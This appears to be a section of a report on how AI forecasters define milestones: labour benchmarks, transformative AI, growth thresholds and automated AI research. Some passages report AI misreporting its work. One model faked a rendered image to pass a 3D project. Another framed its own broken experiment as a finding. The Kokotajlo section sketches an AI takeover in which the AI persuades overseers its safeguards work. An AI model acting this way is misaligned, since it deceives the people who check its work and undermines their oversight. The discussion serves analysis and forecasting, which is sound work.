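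The last ambiguity is whether the list of jobs stays fixed. Most Americans worked on farms in 1800, and machines have since taken over most of that labour. If a forecast made in 1800 had asked when machines would replace "most current work", the milestone would have been reached with tractors, even though later generations found work in offices. But if the list grows to include each new job, AI might never reach the milestone, because people could keep moving to jobs it does badly.

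*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) argues that whether a milestone covers only today's jobs or also new ones may matter less for AI than it did for earlier machines. Electronic calculators replaced human calculators but couldn't do the jobs those people took next. An AI that can do all of today's remote work, and wasn't simply trained for the test, would probably have general skills that also let it do new jobs as they appear. This argument is plausible for a milestone of about 99% of today's remote work. It is less convincing for "most" of that work, because an AI might reach that milestone while still lacking an ability that the new jobs need, such as learning over several months.

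### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Two benchmarks come closest to measuring whether AI can substitute for paid workers at a computer. The first, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), was built by OpenAI researchers and is meant to test AI on economically valuable tasks. The researchers took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. In each sector, they considered only occupations in which at least 60% of the tasks are digital, and picked those with the highest total wages. This gave them 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and financial analysts, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year.

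Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task is a request, often with reference files, for a deliverable such as a spreadsheet or a legal memo. A typical task takes a professional about seven hours.

For the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public, other experts in the same occupation ranked unlabelled pieces of work by humans and AI models. A comparison took them more than an hour on average. It wasn't perfectly blind, since Grok sometimes referred to itself as Grok, and two graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time. The best model was Claude Opus 4.1, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. Experts rated its work as good as the professional's or better in 47.6% of cases. By February 2026 the top score had reached 74%, from GPT-5.2 Pro, according to Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*

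Some analysts object to choosing tasks by their share of GDP. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields, such as chip design and cybersecurity. They built a benchmark around those fields, on which the best model scores 12%. Their choice makes sense for an investor, but someone forecasting the replacement of paid work also needs to know about insurance and government offices, which they deliberately leave out.

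The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, uses work that people have already done for money. Mazeika and colleagues bought past projects from freelancers on Upwork and added some from elsewhere, for a total of 240. The projects include product animations, architectural plans, music arrangements and data analysis. The average project took a person 29 hours and cost $633, although the median cost was $200.

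An AI agent gets the client's brief and files and has to deliver the whole project. Three evaluators compare the result with a freelancer's work on the same project and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The "automation rate" is the percentage of projects that pass. When the benchmark came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. It earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%. Some agents delivered eight seconds of video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

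By July 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 had raised the record to 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. Some of this rise came from better testing conditions. Agents originally had an hour per project, and now have up to 24 hours, additional professional software and a second agent that criticises their work. But an earlier Claude model already had most of the extra time and software when it scored about 4%, so newer models probably account for much of the rise.

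Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others. If it had spent all of that every time, each accepted project would have cost

150 / 0.158 = about $950,

which is more than the average freelancer charged. This is an upper limit, since many runs would have cost less. Even so, a forecaster who cares about cost shouldn't read 15.8% as the share of projects on which AI has become the cheaper choice.

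### Why the two scores are so far apart

GPT-5 had a 39% win rate on GDPval and a 1.7% automation rate on the Remote Labor Index. Both tests are meant to measure economically valuable work, so a forecaster could cite GDPval to argue that replacement is close or the Remote Labor Index to argue that it is far away.

An obvious explanation is that clients are harder to please than graders. But a piece of work can lose a blind comparison on GDPval and still be perfectly usable. When Patwardhan and colleagues had experts look again at GPT-5's losses, the most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar", and only about 29% of the ratings were for work that was bad or worse. If that holds for all of its losses, the share of unusable work was roughly

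0.61 × 0.29 = 18%.

GPT-5 would then have produced something usable on about four-fifths of the GDPval tasks, so a laxer standard can't explain most of the gap.

The kind of work explains more of the difference between results on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. GDPval tasks are mostly research and writing, which suit language models. Remote Labor Index projects mostly produce things that evaluators can look at or listen to, such as 3D models, and AI agents are still clumsy with the software used to make them. Brand and Burnham also blame the length of the freelance projects, but the Center for AI Safety later found that success on its benchmark didn't fall as projects got longer. Agents couldn't do some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, but finished some long coding projects in minutes.

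A whole project also offers more ways to fail. Imagine one with ten parts, each of which the AI gets right 74% of the time. If the client rejects the project when any part is wrong and the errors are independent, the chance of acceptance is

0.74¹⁰ = 5%.

Real errors tend to cluster, so the true chance of finishing a project would be higher. But an AI can still do well on separate pieces of work and deliver very few finished projects.

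The Remote Labor Index is less precise than it looks. Mazeika and colleagues report that their evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but agreement is easy when nearly every project fails. Two evaluators who each passed a random 3% of projects would agree 94% of the time (0.97² + 0.03²). The researchers also rechecked every project that passed, which supports the reported successes better than the agreement rate does.

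Using AI as the judge doesn't solve the problem. The Center for AI Safety tuned an automated judge on older models, and the judge then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, while human evaluators gave it 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, and an evaluator had to open the 3D model to see how poor it was.

Neither benchmark tests a whole job, because both leave out dealing with clients or colleagues and provide the relevant information at the start. GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the instructions to 42% of their original length, leaving it to find out more for itself. Brand and Burnham therefore expect high scores to mean that workers delegate more and spend more of their time checking, not that AI can do their jobs from start to finish.

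### Why the last few per cent matter

Say that a job consists of steps that have to happen one after another. If AI makes a share s of the work instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, the time left is 1 − s of the original, so

speed-up = 1 / (1 − s).

If a job takes 100 hours, automating 90 of those hours gets it done 10 times as fast, and automating nine more gets it done 100 times as fast. A forecaster who treats 90% and 99% automation as nearly the same milestone therefore ignores most of the speedup.

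The formula depends on three strong assumptions. First, AI does its share of the work instantly. If AI is only ten times as fast as a person at its 99% of the work, the overall speed-up is 1 / (0.01 + 0.99/10), or about 9 instead of 100. Second, the human share doesn't grow, but it will if somebody has to check the AI's work. Third, nobody rearranges the work, for example by splitting the human steps among several people or dropping a meeting that no longer seems worth the delay.

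GDPval provides a realistic example of how much checking can matter. The 220 public tasks took a professional 404 minutes on average, and GPT-5 was about 90 times as fast. But an expert needed 109 minutes to review its work. If the expert then redid the whole task in the 61% of cases where GPT-5 didn't win, the average time would be

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes,

which is only 1.12 times as fast as working without AI. With GPT-4o, which won much less often, using AI would have made the expert slower. Even a model that never needed correcting would produce a speed-up of only 404 / 113.5, or 3.6, unless experts learned to trust it and spent less time on reviews. Patwardhan and colleagues think their method is too harsh on the models, since people get faster at reviewing with practice. It also ignores the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which would push the other way.

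A similar limit applies when different people do the different kinds of work. *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient, describes an imaginary economy that produces only articles and buildings. If AI makes writing 100 times faster but doesn't speed up construction, the economy might only double in size, because articles can't replace buildings.

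Replacing 99% of remote jobs wouldn't necessarily make the economy 100 times as productive, because the formula applies to shares of work within one process. Across the economy, the effect depends on which jobs remain as well as how many. If the remaining 1% belong to the people who must approve every new drug, they could slow down a whole industry, but jobs in businesses that nobody else depends on won't slow anyone else down.

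The last few per cent may also take a very long time. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee et al., 2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations in which experienced workers judged AI's performance on some 6,000 text-based tasks. It found that AI mostly improves gradually across many tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps. That makes it less likely that 90% and 99% will arrive together. Physical work could take much longer. Anthropic estimates that in each of the past 50 years or so, robots became able to do about 2% of the physical work they previously couldn't. If the quarter they still can't do kept shrinking at that rate, robots wouldn't reach 99% of physical work for another 160 years. AI may well speed this up a lot, so 160 years is a poor forecast, but it shows how much later than 75% the 99% milestone could arrive.

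Ord is wary of the remote-jobs question partly for this reason. Answering it requires estimating how hard the last 1% of jobs will be to automate, and some of those may stay with humans because of legal responsibility or personal relationships. Their difficulty could determine the date even though it has little bearing on when AI becomes powerful enough to worry about. A 90% threshold would depend less on these unusual jobs, but by the arithmetic above it would also describe a much smaller change.

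### Jobs that stay human

Some work will probably stay with people no matter how capable AI becomes. People may prefer a human therapist or singer, and unions and governments can protect jobs. The Gradient's example is the London Underground, whose drivers earn close to twice the national median wage even though the technology to replace them, at least partly, has existed for decades. If a milestone requires AI to have replaced 99% of workers, protections like these could delay it indefinitely.

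The usual reply is that the milestone should require only the ability to substitute for workers, as the survey questions about HLMI and FAOL do. A train would then count as automatable once it can run safely without a driver, even if a union agreement keeps one on board. This is the right choice for anyone who wants to know what AI can do, because the agreement doesn't affect how well the software drives.

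The reply works less well when the human is part of what the customer is buying. Patients might be unable to distinguish an AI's advice from a good therapist's, but if they stop finding it helpful once they learn it came from an AI, it isn't clear that the AI can do the therapist's job. A forecaster could exclude such jobs, as HLMI does, or count only the quality of the advice. Either choice is defensible if the forecast question states it clearly.

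Separating ability from adoption also loses one advantage of paid work as a target, which is that employers judge it strictly. They are strict because their own money is at stake, and that is true only when they use the machine. A benchmark has to rely on hired graders instead. Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index spent 11 minutes on the average project, far less than a client would spend checking the plans for a house they were going to live in.

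One compromise is for employers to give AI their own tasks and judge the results by the standards they apply to staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) did this at the research organisation Epoch AI, with tasks such as designing graphics and planning research projects. In October the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back their work on every task. In one experiment, Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the test runs couldn't return an answer, then reported this as an important finding about the models it was testing. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer models, and none of the six met the standard for employees.

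Epoch is a small organisation with unusual work, so these results are weak evidence about accountants or call centres. But in at least one case, ability led to adoption. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch has since partly automated that step in its daily work.

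## Should forecasts target economic growth or social change?

Epoch's automated charts save its staff some time but change little for anyone else. Some forecasters want to predict the arrival of AI that changes how most people live. They define this milestone by its effects and leave open what sort of AI will produce them.

### Transformative AI

The best-known milestone of this kind is transformative AI (TAI). *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) describes it as AI that "precipitates a transition comparable to" the agricultural or industrial revolution, or an even bigger one. Karnofsky was writing for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that compares causes by how many people they affect and how deeply. For that purpose, it doesn't matter whether a machine has emotions or thinks as we do. An AI excellent at designing experiments might speed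 up technological progress as much as the industrial revolution did, even if it couldn't run a shop.

This definition leaves a lot to judgement, so Karnofsky added a more detailed one. AI counts as transformative if it meets any of these conditions:

- It can do everything human scientists do, unaided, to develop a technology that then drives a transition of this size.
- It can do, unaided and at about the cost of employing people, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of its wages.
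- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, as advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

The condition about jobs concerns what AI can do, while the rough definition concerns what happens to the world. Karnofsky thought AI that met the detailed definition would quite likely meet the rough one too, but he acknowledged that neither strictly implies the other.

It is also unclear what counts as "comparable". By one set of estimates, the world economy almost tripled between 1760 and 1840 and grew about thirtyfold between 1940 and 2020, so on output alone the computer age has already surpassed the industrial revolution. Historians single out the earlier period because it began the growth that has continued ever since.

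*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) separates three levels of change to reduce the vagueness. Change at every level is practically irreversible, meaning no motivated group could undo it with the knowledge and resources available.

| Level | What changes | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | One domain, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons |
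| Transformative | Most important aspects of life | Electricity |
| Radically transformative | The same, but enough to shift measures of human progress drastically | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

On Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's scale, AI that raised productivity in every industry, as electricity did, would be "transformative". It wouldn't meet Karnofsky's definition, which requires what they call radical transformation. Open Philanthropy later published a note to stress how extreme a change it meant, because people often use "transformative" for much smaller ones.

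The LEAP survey gives an idea of how much the choice of level matters. In the survey's spring 2026 wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked where AI would rank by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which the writer Nate Silver devised to compare technologies' impact on society. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8 (the century), agriculture at level 9 (the millennium) and the rise of humans at level 10 (the epoch).

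On average, experts gave AI a 35% chance of being at level 8, 24% of level 9 and 11% of level 10. That adds up to a 70% chance that AI would matter at least as much as electricity (level 8 or above) and a 35% chance that it would matter at least as much as agriculture (level 9 or above). Two people who shared these views could put the probability of "transformative AI by 2040" at 70% or 35%, depending on whose definition they used. The superforecasters' figures were almost the same.

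Among people who answered both times, the experts' average level rose from 7.86 in the summer of 2025 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. But about three-quarters of these respondents stayed within one level of their earlier answer, and 11% went down by more than one.

### Which AI "precipitates" the change?

Forecasters who agree on the size of the change can still disagree about which AI causes it. In an example from Stein-Perlman's *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines*, the AI of 2025 would take ten years to transform the world, but the AI of 2026 would take only one, so the transformation happens in 2027. A forecaster could date transformative AI to 2025, when AI first becomes capable of causing the transition, to 2026, when the AI that actually causes it appears, or to 2027, when the world has changed.

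If any delay between TAI's arrival and its economic effects is acceptable, TAI may already be here. Someone who thinks today's AI would transform the economy over fifty years, even without further progress, would have to say that TAI has arrived.

Ajeya Cotra's definition of TAI avoids this by limiting the delay. She told Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, that a model is transformative if dropping it into today's world would double the economy within a couple of years, with growth continuing to accelerate. The model could be superhuman at some things and have gaps elsewhere. Fixing the date of the economy also keeps the milestone from shifting as weaker AI changes the world. However, the test is hypothetical, because nobody can put a model from 2032 into the economy of 2021.

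### Growth thresholds

Cotra also quantifies the change, defining TAI as AI that makes the world economy grow ten times as fast, so that it doubles every two and a half years instead of about every 25. She admits that a definition based on impact is less concrete, but she wanted to avoid arguments about whether the AI would be a single program or could love.

If output doubles every T years, the annual growth rate is

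g = 2^(1/T) − 1.

With T = 2.5, growth is 32% a year. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) uses nearly the same threshold, calling growth in world output "explosive" when it exceeds 30% a year.

Paul Christiano uses doubling times to distinguish a gradual transition from a sudden one. As quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he expects a complete four-year interval in which world output doubles before the first one-year interval in which it doubles.

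| Threshold | Doubling time | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| World economy since 1900 | about 23 years | 3% |
| Transformative AI in the 2022 tournament survey | 5 years | 15% |
| Christiano's four-year doubling | 4 years | 19% |
| Davidson's explosive growth | 2.6 years | 30% |
| Cotra's transformative AI | 2.5 years | 32% |
| Christiano's one-year doubling | 1 year | 100% |

To see how Christiano's test works, imagine that the economy grows by 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% in four successive years, and then by 100% in the fifth. Over the first four years, output is multiplied by

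1.05 × 1.10 × 1.20 × 1.50 = 2.08,

so the four-year doubling comes first and the transition counts as gradual. If growth in those years is 3%, 3%, 10% and 30%, output is multiplied by only 1.52, and the 100% year arrives without a four-year doubling before it. Governments would have had much less warning. Christiano gave this sudden kind of transition a probability of about one-third.

His test is useful for arguments about how much warning we would get, but not about when the transition would happen. Someone who expects a gradual transition in the 2030s gives the same answer as someone who expects one in the 2090s. Nobody can score either forecast until output doubles within four years, which may never happen.

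Cotra's threshold is also harder to check than it looks, because her definition assumes that people use the AI wherever it would be profitable. She pointed out in the Future of Life Institute's *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence* that developers may use it for something else, such as gaining a military advantage. The AI would then meet the threshold even though the extra growth never appeared in the statistics.

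### The case against GDP

Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* is the most thorough criticism of growth as a milestone. He thinks people who work on AI risk should care about the point of no return, when they lose most of their ability to reduce that risk. AI would cause both faster growth and the point of no return, but the two might require different AI abilities and follow them after different delays. He sees no reason to assume that they would arrive together.

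For example, suppose AI learns to do most jobs in 2029 and becomes capable of seizing power in 2031. If companies need six years to build the robots and factories, growth takes off in 2035. If a takeover takes one year, the point of no return comes in 2032. Economic growth would then give no warning of the takeover, even though AI could do most jobs two years before it could seize power.

Cost could have a similar effect. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run would be too expensive to replace office workers, but a political faction might be able to afford it as an adviser. Rival superpowers might also keep their best systems off the market. Kokotajlo suggests that, to pass the point of no return, AI might only have to persuade those in charge that its safeguards work and that the people asking for more are paranoid.

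He offers European colonialism as a precedent. By 1700 European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans, but world output didn't start growing much faster until around 1850. Somebody watching world output would have seen almost nothing unusual while much of the world lost its independence.

Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on this analogy, since the point of no return could also coincide with faster growth or come years after it. His argument shows only that GDP might miss the decisive event. Anyone who thinks AI would need a large industrial base to escape human control will expect growth to come first. But even a moderate chance that he is right makes GDP a poor warning sign for people worried about losing control. It remains a sensible target for a finance ministry that has to plan pensions and tax revenue.

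GDP has another weakness, which applies even when AI spreads quickly. Statisticians weight each product's growth by its share of spending, so a product that becomes extremely cheap may count for little. Say that people spend 2% of their money on legal advice, and that over ten years AI gives them a hundred times as much advice for the same total bill. Measured output rises by a factor of about

100^0.02 = 1.10.

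That adds roughly one percentage point to annual growth for a decade. The legal system might be unrecognisable by then, with a hundred times as many contracts and complaints, but the economy would still be far from every threshold in the table.

### What economists expect

Economists mostly don't expect AI to reach those thresholds. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a working paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. It described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked respondents what would happen to the American economy in each case.

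In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It finishes years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as people are today. Respondents knew that the scenarios described what AI could do and that real-world use could lag behind.

Assuming rapid AI progress, the experts forecast economic growth of about 4% a year, while the economists among them forecast 3.5%. They expected labour-force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. They attributed about half of that fall, or about 10 million lost jobs, to AI. These are big changes, but the United States grew at similar rates after the Second World War, and participation was similarly low before women entered the workforce in large numbers.

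After twenty years, an economy is 1.5 times its original size if it grows by 2% a year, 2.2 times at 4%, and 190 times at 30%. The AI in the rapid scenario would probably meet Karnofsky's condition about jobs, so a forecaster who used that condition could date TAI to 2030. One who used Davidson's threshold would conclude from the same economists' forecasts that TAI hadn't arrived by 2050.

The survey also suggests that better forecasts of AI's abilities wouldn't resolve most of the disagreement about growth. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less about how soon it would exist. The average economist gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid progress by 2030. Without assuming any scenario, the median respondent in every group still expected annual growth of only 2.5%, compared with a typical official or private medium-run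 forecast of 2.0%.

Economists' reasons for expecting so little change included slow adoption, an ageing population, bottlenecks in infrastructure and the record of earlier technologies. Davidson's case for explosive growth depends on AI being unlike those technologies. For most of the past 10,000 years, he argues, higher output supported more people, who produced more ideas, which raised output again. That loop weakened when richer societies began having fewer children. If AI can replace human labour, extra output can pay for more AI workers, which restarts the loop.

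Davidson didn't think this was certain or even likely. In 2021, in a summary for Open Philanthropy, he put the chance that human-level AI would arrive in time for explosive growth this century at over 30%, and the chance that such growth would then follow at over one-third. Multiplying them gives

0.30 × 1/3 = 0.10,

which is how he reached "at least 10%". He also gave at least a 25% chance to the opposite outcome, a world economy that takes about fifty years to double by 2100.

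Epoch AI's more recent *AI and explosive growth redux* describes a model that adds obstacles such as uncertain investors and the difficulty of moving workers between jobs. The work led its researchers to think explosive growth could happen in a wider range of circumstances than they had expected, though they admit that no single model can include every bottleneck. Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth* argues that physical work is the weakest part of the case, because most jobs involve acting in the physical world and advocates are vague about how progress in thinking would carry over to it.

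Economists have a much better record of past growth to draw on, but no machine in that record could replace people at most tasks. Their 3.5% growth forecast for the rapid scenario depends heavily on how long it takes to put such machines to use.

### Do institutions set the pace?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who view AI as "normal technology", think it could transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, but they expect this to take decades. They therefore accept something close to Karnofsky's milestone while rejecting the idea that a laboratory can bring it about overnight. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote to AI researchers published in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan argued that no milestone a company might reach in the lab "will suddenly put us all out of work".

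Narayanan divides the process into four phases. Developers improve the models, companies turn them into products, early adopters learn to use the products, and organisations restructure around what the technology can do. The last phase is the slowest. Factory owners who replaced their steam engines with electric generators gained little until they had also redesigned the factory floor and changed how they hired and trained people. Narayanan says this phase hasn't really begun for AI, even in software engineering.

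Software also shows why a sharp rise in ability can have a modest effect. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of the work. The rest is deciding what to build, then testing, integrating and taking responsibility for it. If AI made the coding instantaneous and left everything else unchanged, the whole job would go only

1 / (1 − 1/3) = 1.5

times as fast. He thinks the remaining two-thirds may even be growing.

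Reliability is another obstacle. If an agent that succeeds 70% of the time always succeeds at the same tasks, a company can safely give it those tasks, but if it fails unpredictably, somebody has to check all its work. Narayanan's team measured models released over about two years and found that accuracy rose greatly, while reliability improved by only five to ten percentage points.

The employment figures he cites fit his view. Radiology employment has grown in the decade since the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted that the profession would nearly disappear within five years. The number of human translators has stayed roughly stable, although machine translation came close to human quality almost ten years ago.

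Broader evidence, which Karger and colleagues reviewed in March 2026, is more mixed. One American study found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. Researchers in Denmark found a similar decline, but it wasn't closely linked to whether firms had adopted AI. Another study found that employment in highly exposed sectors had lagged behind the rest of the economy since late 2022, but that wages there hadn't fallen. A fourth found that the overall mix of occupations was broadly stable.

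These figures count against the idea that AI had already caused mass unemployment by early 2026. They are much weaker evidence about the next ten years, because people who expect a sudden transition also expect the labour market to look fairly normal until shortly before it.

Their main reply is that AI will soon automate AI research. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* describes how progress could become too fast for weaker AI technologies to spread before stronger ones arrive. While a hospital was still negotiating the contract for one system, the developer would already have a far more capable one. The slow adoption of today's products would then be a poor guide to what happened next.

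Narayanan says his framework holds only "unless and until" such a break occurs. But he expects automated research to help most with things a computer can check, such as a model's speed, and least with creativity. He also points out that much of the delay occurs outside the laboratory. Clinical trials can take 10 to 15 years, so a drug that an AI designed in 2028 might not reach most patients until around 2040.

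Intelligence alone can't remove the delay caused by trials, but many uses of AI don't need anybody's permission. Convergence Analysis, a research group that favours TAI as a milestone, argues that "adoption" is the wrong way to think about highly capable agents that act on their own, since the pace of change would depend on the agents' goals and abilities. An existing law firm might take twenty years to reorganise around AI, but a new firm made up mostly of AI agents could start taking the older firm's clients in its first year if the law allowed it to practise.

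## Should forecasts target the automation of AI research?

AI companies can use a new system in their own research as soon as they have built it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from Apollo Research, cites Anthropic's estimate that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at the company at any one time in August 2026. AI could therefore take over most AI research while other workplaces have changed little.

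Automating AI research would also bring later milestones forward. In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast, even without runaway acceleration. Suppose that AI able to do every desk job is twelve years away at the old pace. If companies automate AI research after two years and progress triples, the remaining ten years of work take 3.3 years, so AI can do every desk job after 5.3 years. If automation takes five years instead, that date moves to 7.3 years, so a three-year error in forecasting automation causes a two-year error in forecasting desk jobs.

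Governments have their own reason to want to know when AI research will be automated. Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) that laws and institutions may not speed up along with AI. If dangerous abilities arrive in one year instead of three, the people responding to them still need just as much time to agree on a plan.

### The "would rather fire its humans" test

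The AI Futures Project forecasts three milestones on this path. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) places the first, the Automated Coder (AC), at the point where a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) extends this test to all AI research, including choosing what to investigate, and compares AI with the world's best researchers working without AI, not just with the company's own staff. Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) must also match the top experts in virtually every other kind of mental work, including law and medicine.

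The test for AC compares two losses. If V(AI) is what the company's software work would be worth with AI alone, and V(humans) is what it would be worth with the engineers alone, AC has arrived when

V(AI) > V(humans).

Suppose a company's engineers alone would produce 100 units of useful software a year, AI alone would produce 110, and the two together produce 400. The company passes the test because it would keep the AI over the engineers if it had to choose. But firing the engineers would cut output from 400 to 110, so it has good reason to keep both. AC can therefore arrive without any layoffs, in which case layoff counts would not reveal it.

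Nobody outside the company can see these three numbers. Outsiders may not even have used the relevant AI, since companies often keep their strongest models for internal work. The company itself can only estimate the numbers, because it never has to make the choice. The estimate also depends on how much the engineers rely on AI. Claude wrote more than 90% of the code that Anthropic was merging into its codebase in November 2026, according to Pistillo and colleagues. If a company suddenly took AI away, its engineers would have to maintain programs they hadn't written and might not understand. A forecaster should say whether the comparison is with the engineers on their first day without AI or after a year of adjusting.

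TED-AI's wording is a problem too, because the AI Futures Project's short definition omits speed and cost. An earlier version, in *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, also required the AI to work at least twice as fast as the experts and cost no more than five times as much. An AI that matched the best lawyers but cost a thousand times as much might meet the short definition but would clearly fail the earlier one.

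### A forecast from coding speed

In August 2026 the group published a simple way to forecast AC from uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so subtracting 1 leaves only the gain. If u is today's uplift, U the uplift at AC and d the time in which the gain doubles, the wait is

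t = d × log₂[(U − 1) / (u − 1)].

Kokotajlo's median estimates were u = 2, U = 20 and d = 5 months. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 = 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so AC would arrive in May 2028. If the gain doubles every 3.5 months instead, the wait is about 15 months and AC would arrive in November 2027.

The other two inputs matter as well.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time of the gain | Uplift at AC | Wait |
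|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 months |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 15 months |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 months |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | 33 months |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | 13 months |
| 2 | 5 months | 4 | 8 months |

The group's full model has a median uplift of 32 at AC, and using 32 instead of 20 adds only four months. The last row comes from the invented company above, which passes the test with an uplift of 400 / 100 = 4. The definition of AC doesn't fix the uplift at 20. If humans and AI are much more productive together than apart, the uplift at AC could be higher or lower than the forecasters think, and they have no past case to check their estimate against.

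Estimates of today's uplift vary widely. METR measured a factor of 1.04 to 1.2 in a study of software developers, but thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them a lot were less willing to take part. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's staff typically answered 4. Kokotajlo settled on 2 after considering these figures and other researchers' opinions.

### How far can you trust staff surveys?

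The doubling time comes mainly from surveys of Anthropic's employees, whose reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The gain above 1 therefore grew 12-fold, from 0.25 to 3, which implies a doubling time of about two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to 3.5 months because the later answers followed the arrival of an unusually strong model, Mythos Preview. Kokotajlo then raised his estimate to 5 months, partly because researchers he respects thought growth was slower.

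Employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) thought a survey of employees about this provided little evidence about risk. METR objected to the sample size and the framing of the questions, and its earlier research had shown that calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get.

A constant bias in what staff report wouldn't affect the estimated doubling time. If they always report three times the true gain, the factor of 3 cancels when you compare two surveys. But the bias would make today's uplift look too high, and by the formula above that would make the forecast date for AC too early by log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 doublings, or eight months at Kokotajlo's rate. He avoids most of this error by starting from an uplift of 2 instead of 4.

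A growing bias is worse. If the first survey was accurate and the second reported three times the true gain, the true gain would have risen from 0.25 to 1, and the uncorrected doubling time would be 3.5 months instead of two. The bias could easily grow, because as AI improves, people use it for extra jobs they would never have done by hand, such as building an optional dashboard, and they may count all the hours those jobs would have taken by hand as time saved.

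Counting lines of code doesn't get around the problem. Thomas Kwa of METR has tried to estimate researchers' uplift from the growth in Anthropic's code, though some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. If engineers used to spend half their time coding, and each piece of code still needs as much other work as before, even instant coding can only double the amount of code they produce. A much larger rise could mean that AI has sped up the other work too, or that engineers now write a lot of code that wasn't worth writing before.

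### How the forecasts moved

The group has revised its forecasts several times in a year. The table gives medians, except in the last row, for which the group said only that SAR would probably arrive in 2027.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | AC | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
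| 10 November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |

The April change happened mainly because AI agents had improved at coding faster than the forecasters expected, as measured by time horizons and the number of paying users. In August, Lifland and colleagues added uplift and revenue to their methods and found that all three gave similar dates for AC.

The last row shows a bigger change than the dates suggest, because the milestone is harder. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the three, gave SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland didn't expect even AC until 2030. Less than three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected SAR in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. They also gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

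This change looks less drastic given how uncertain the forecasters already were. The middle 80% of Lifland's August distribution for AC ran from June 2027 to October 2070. He had always allowed for an early date, and new evidence made it much more likely.

### Inside Anthropic

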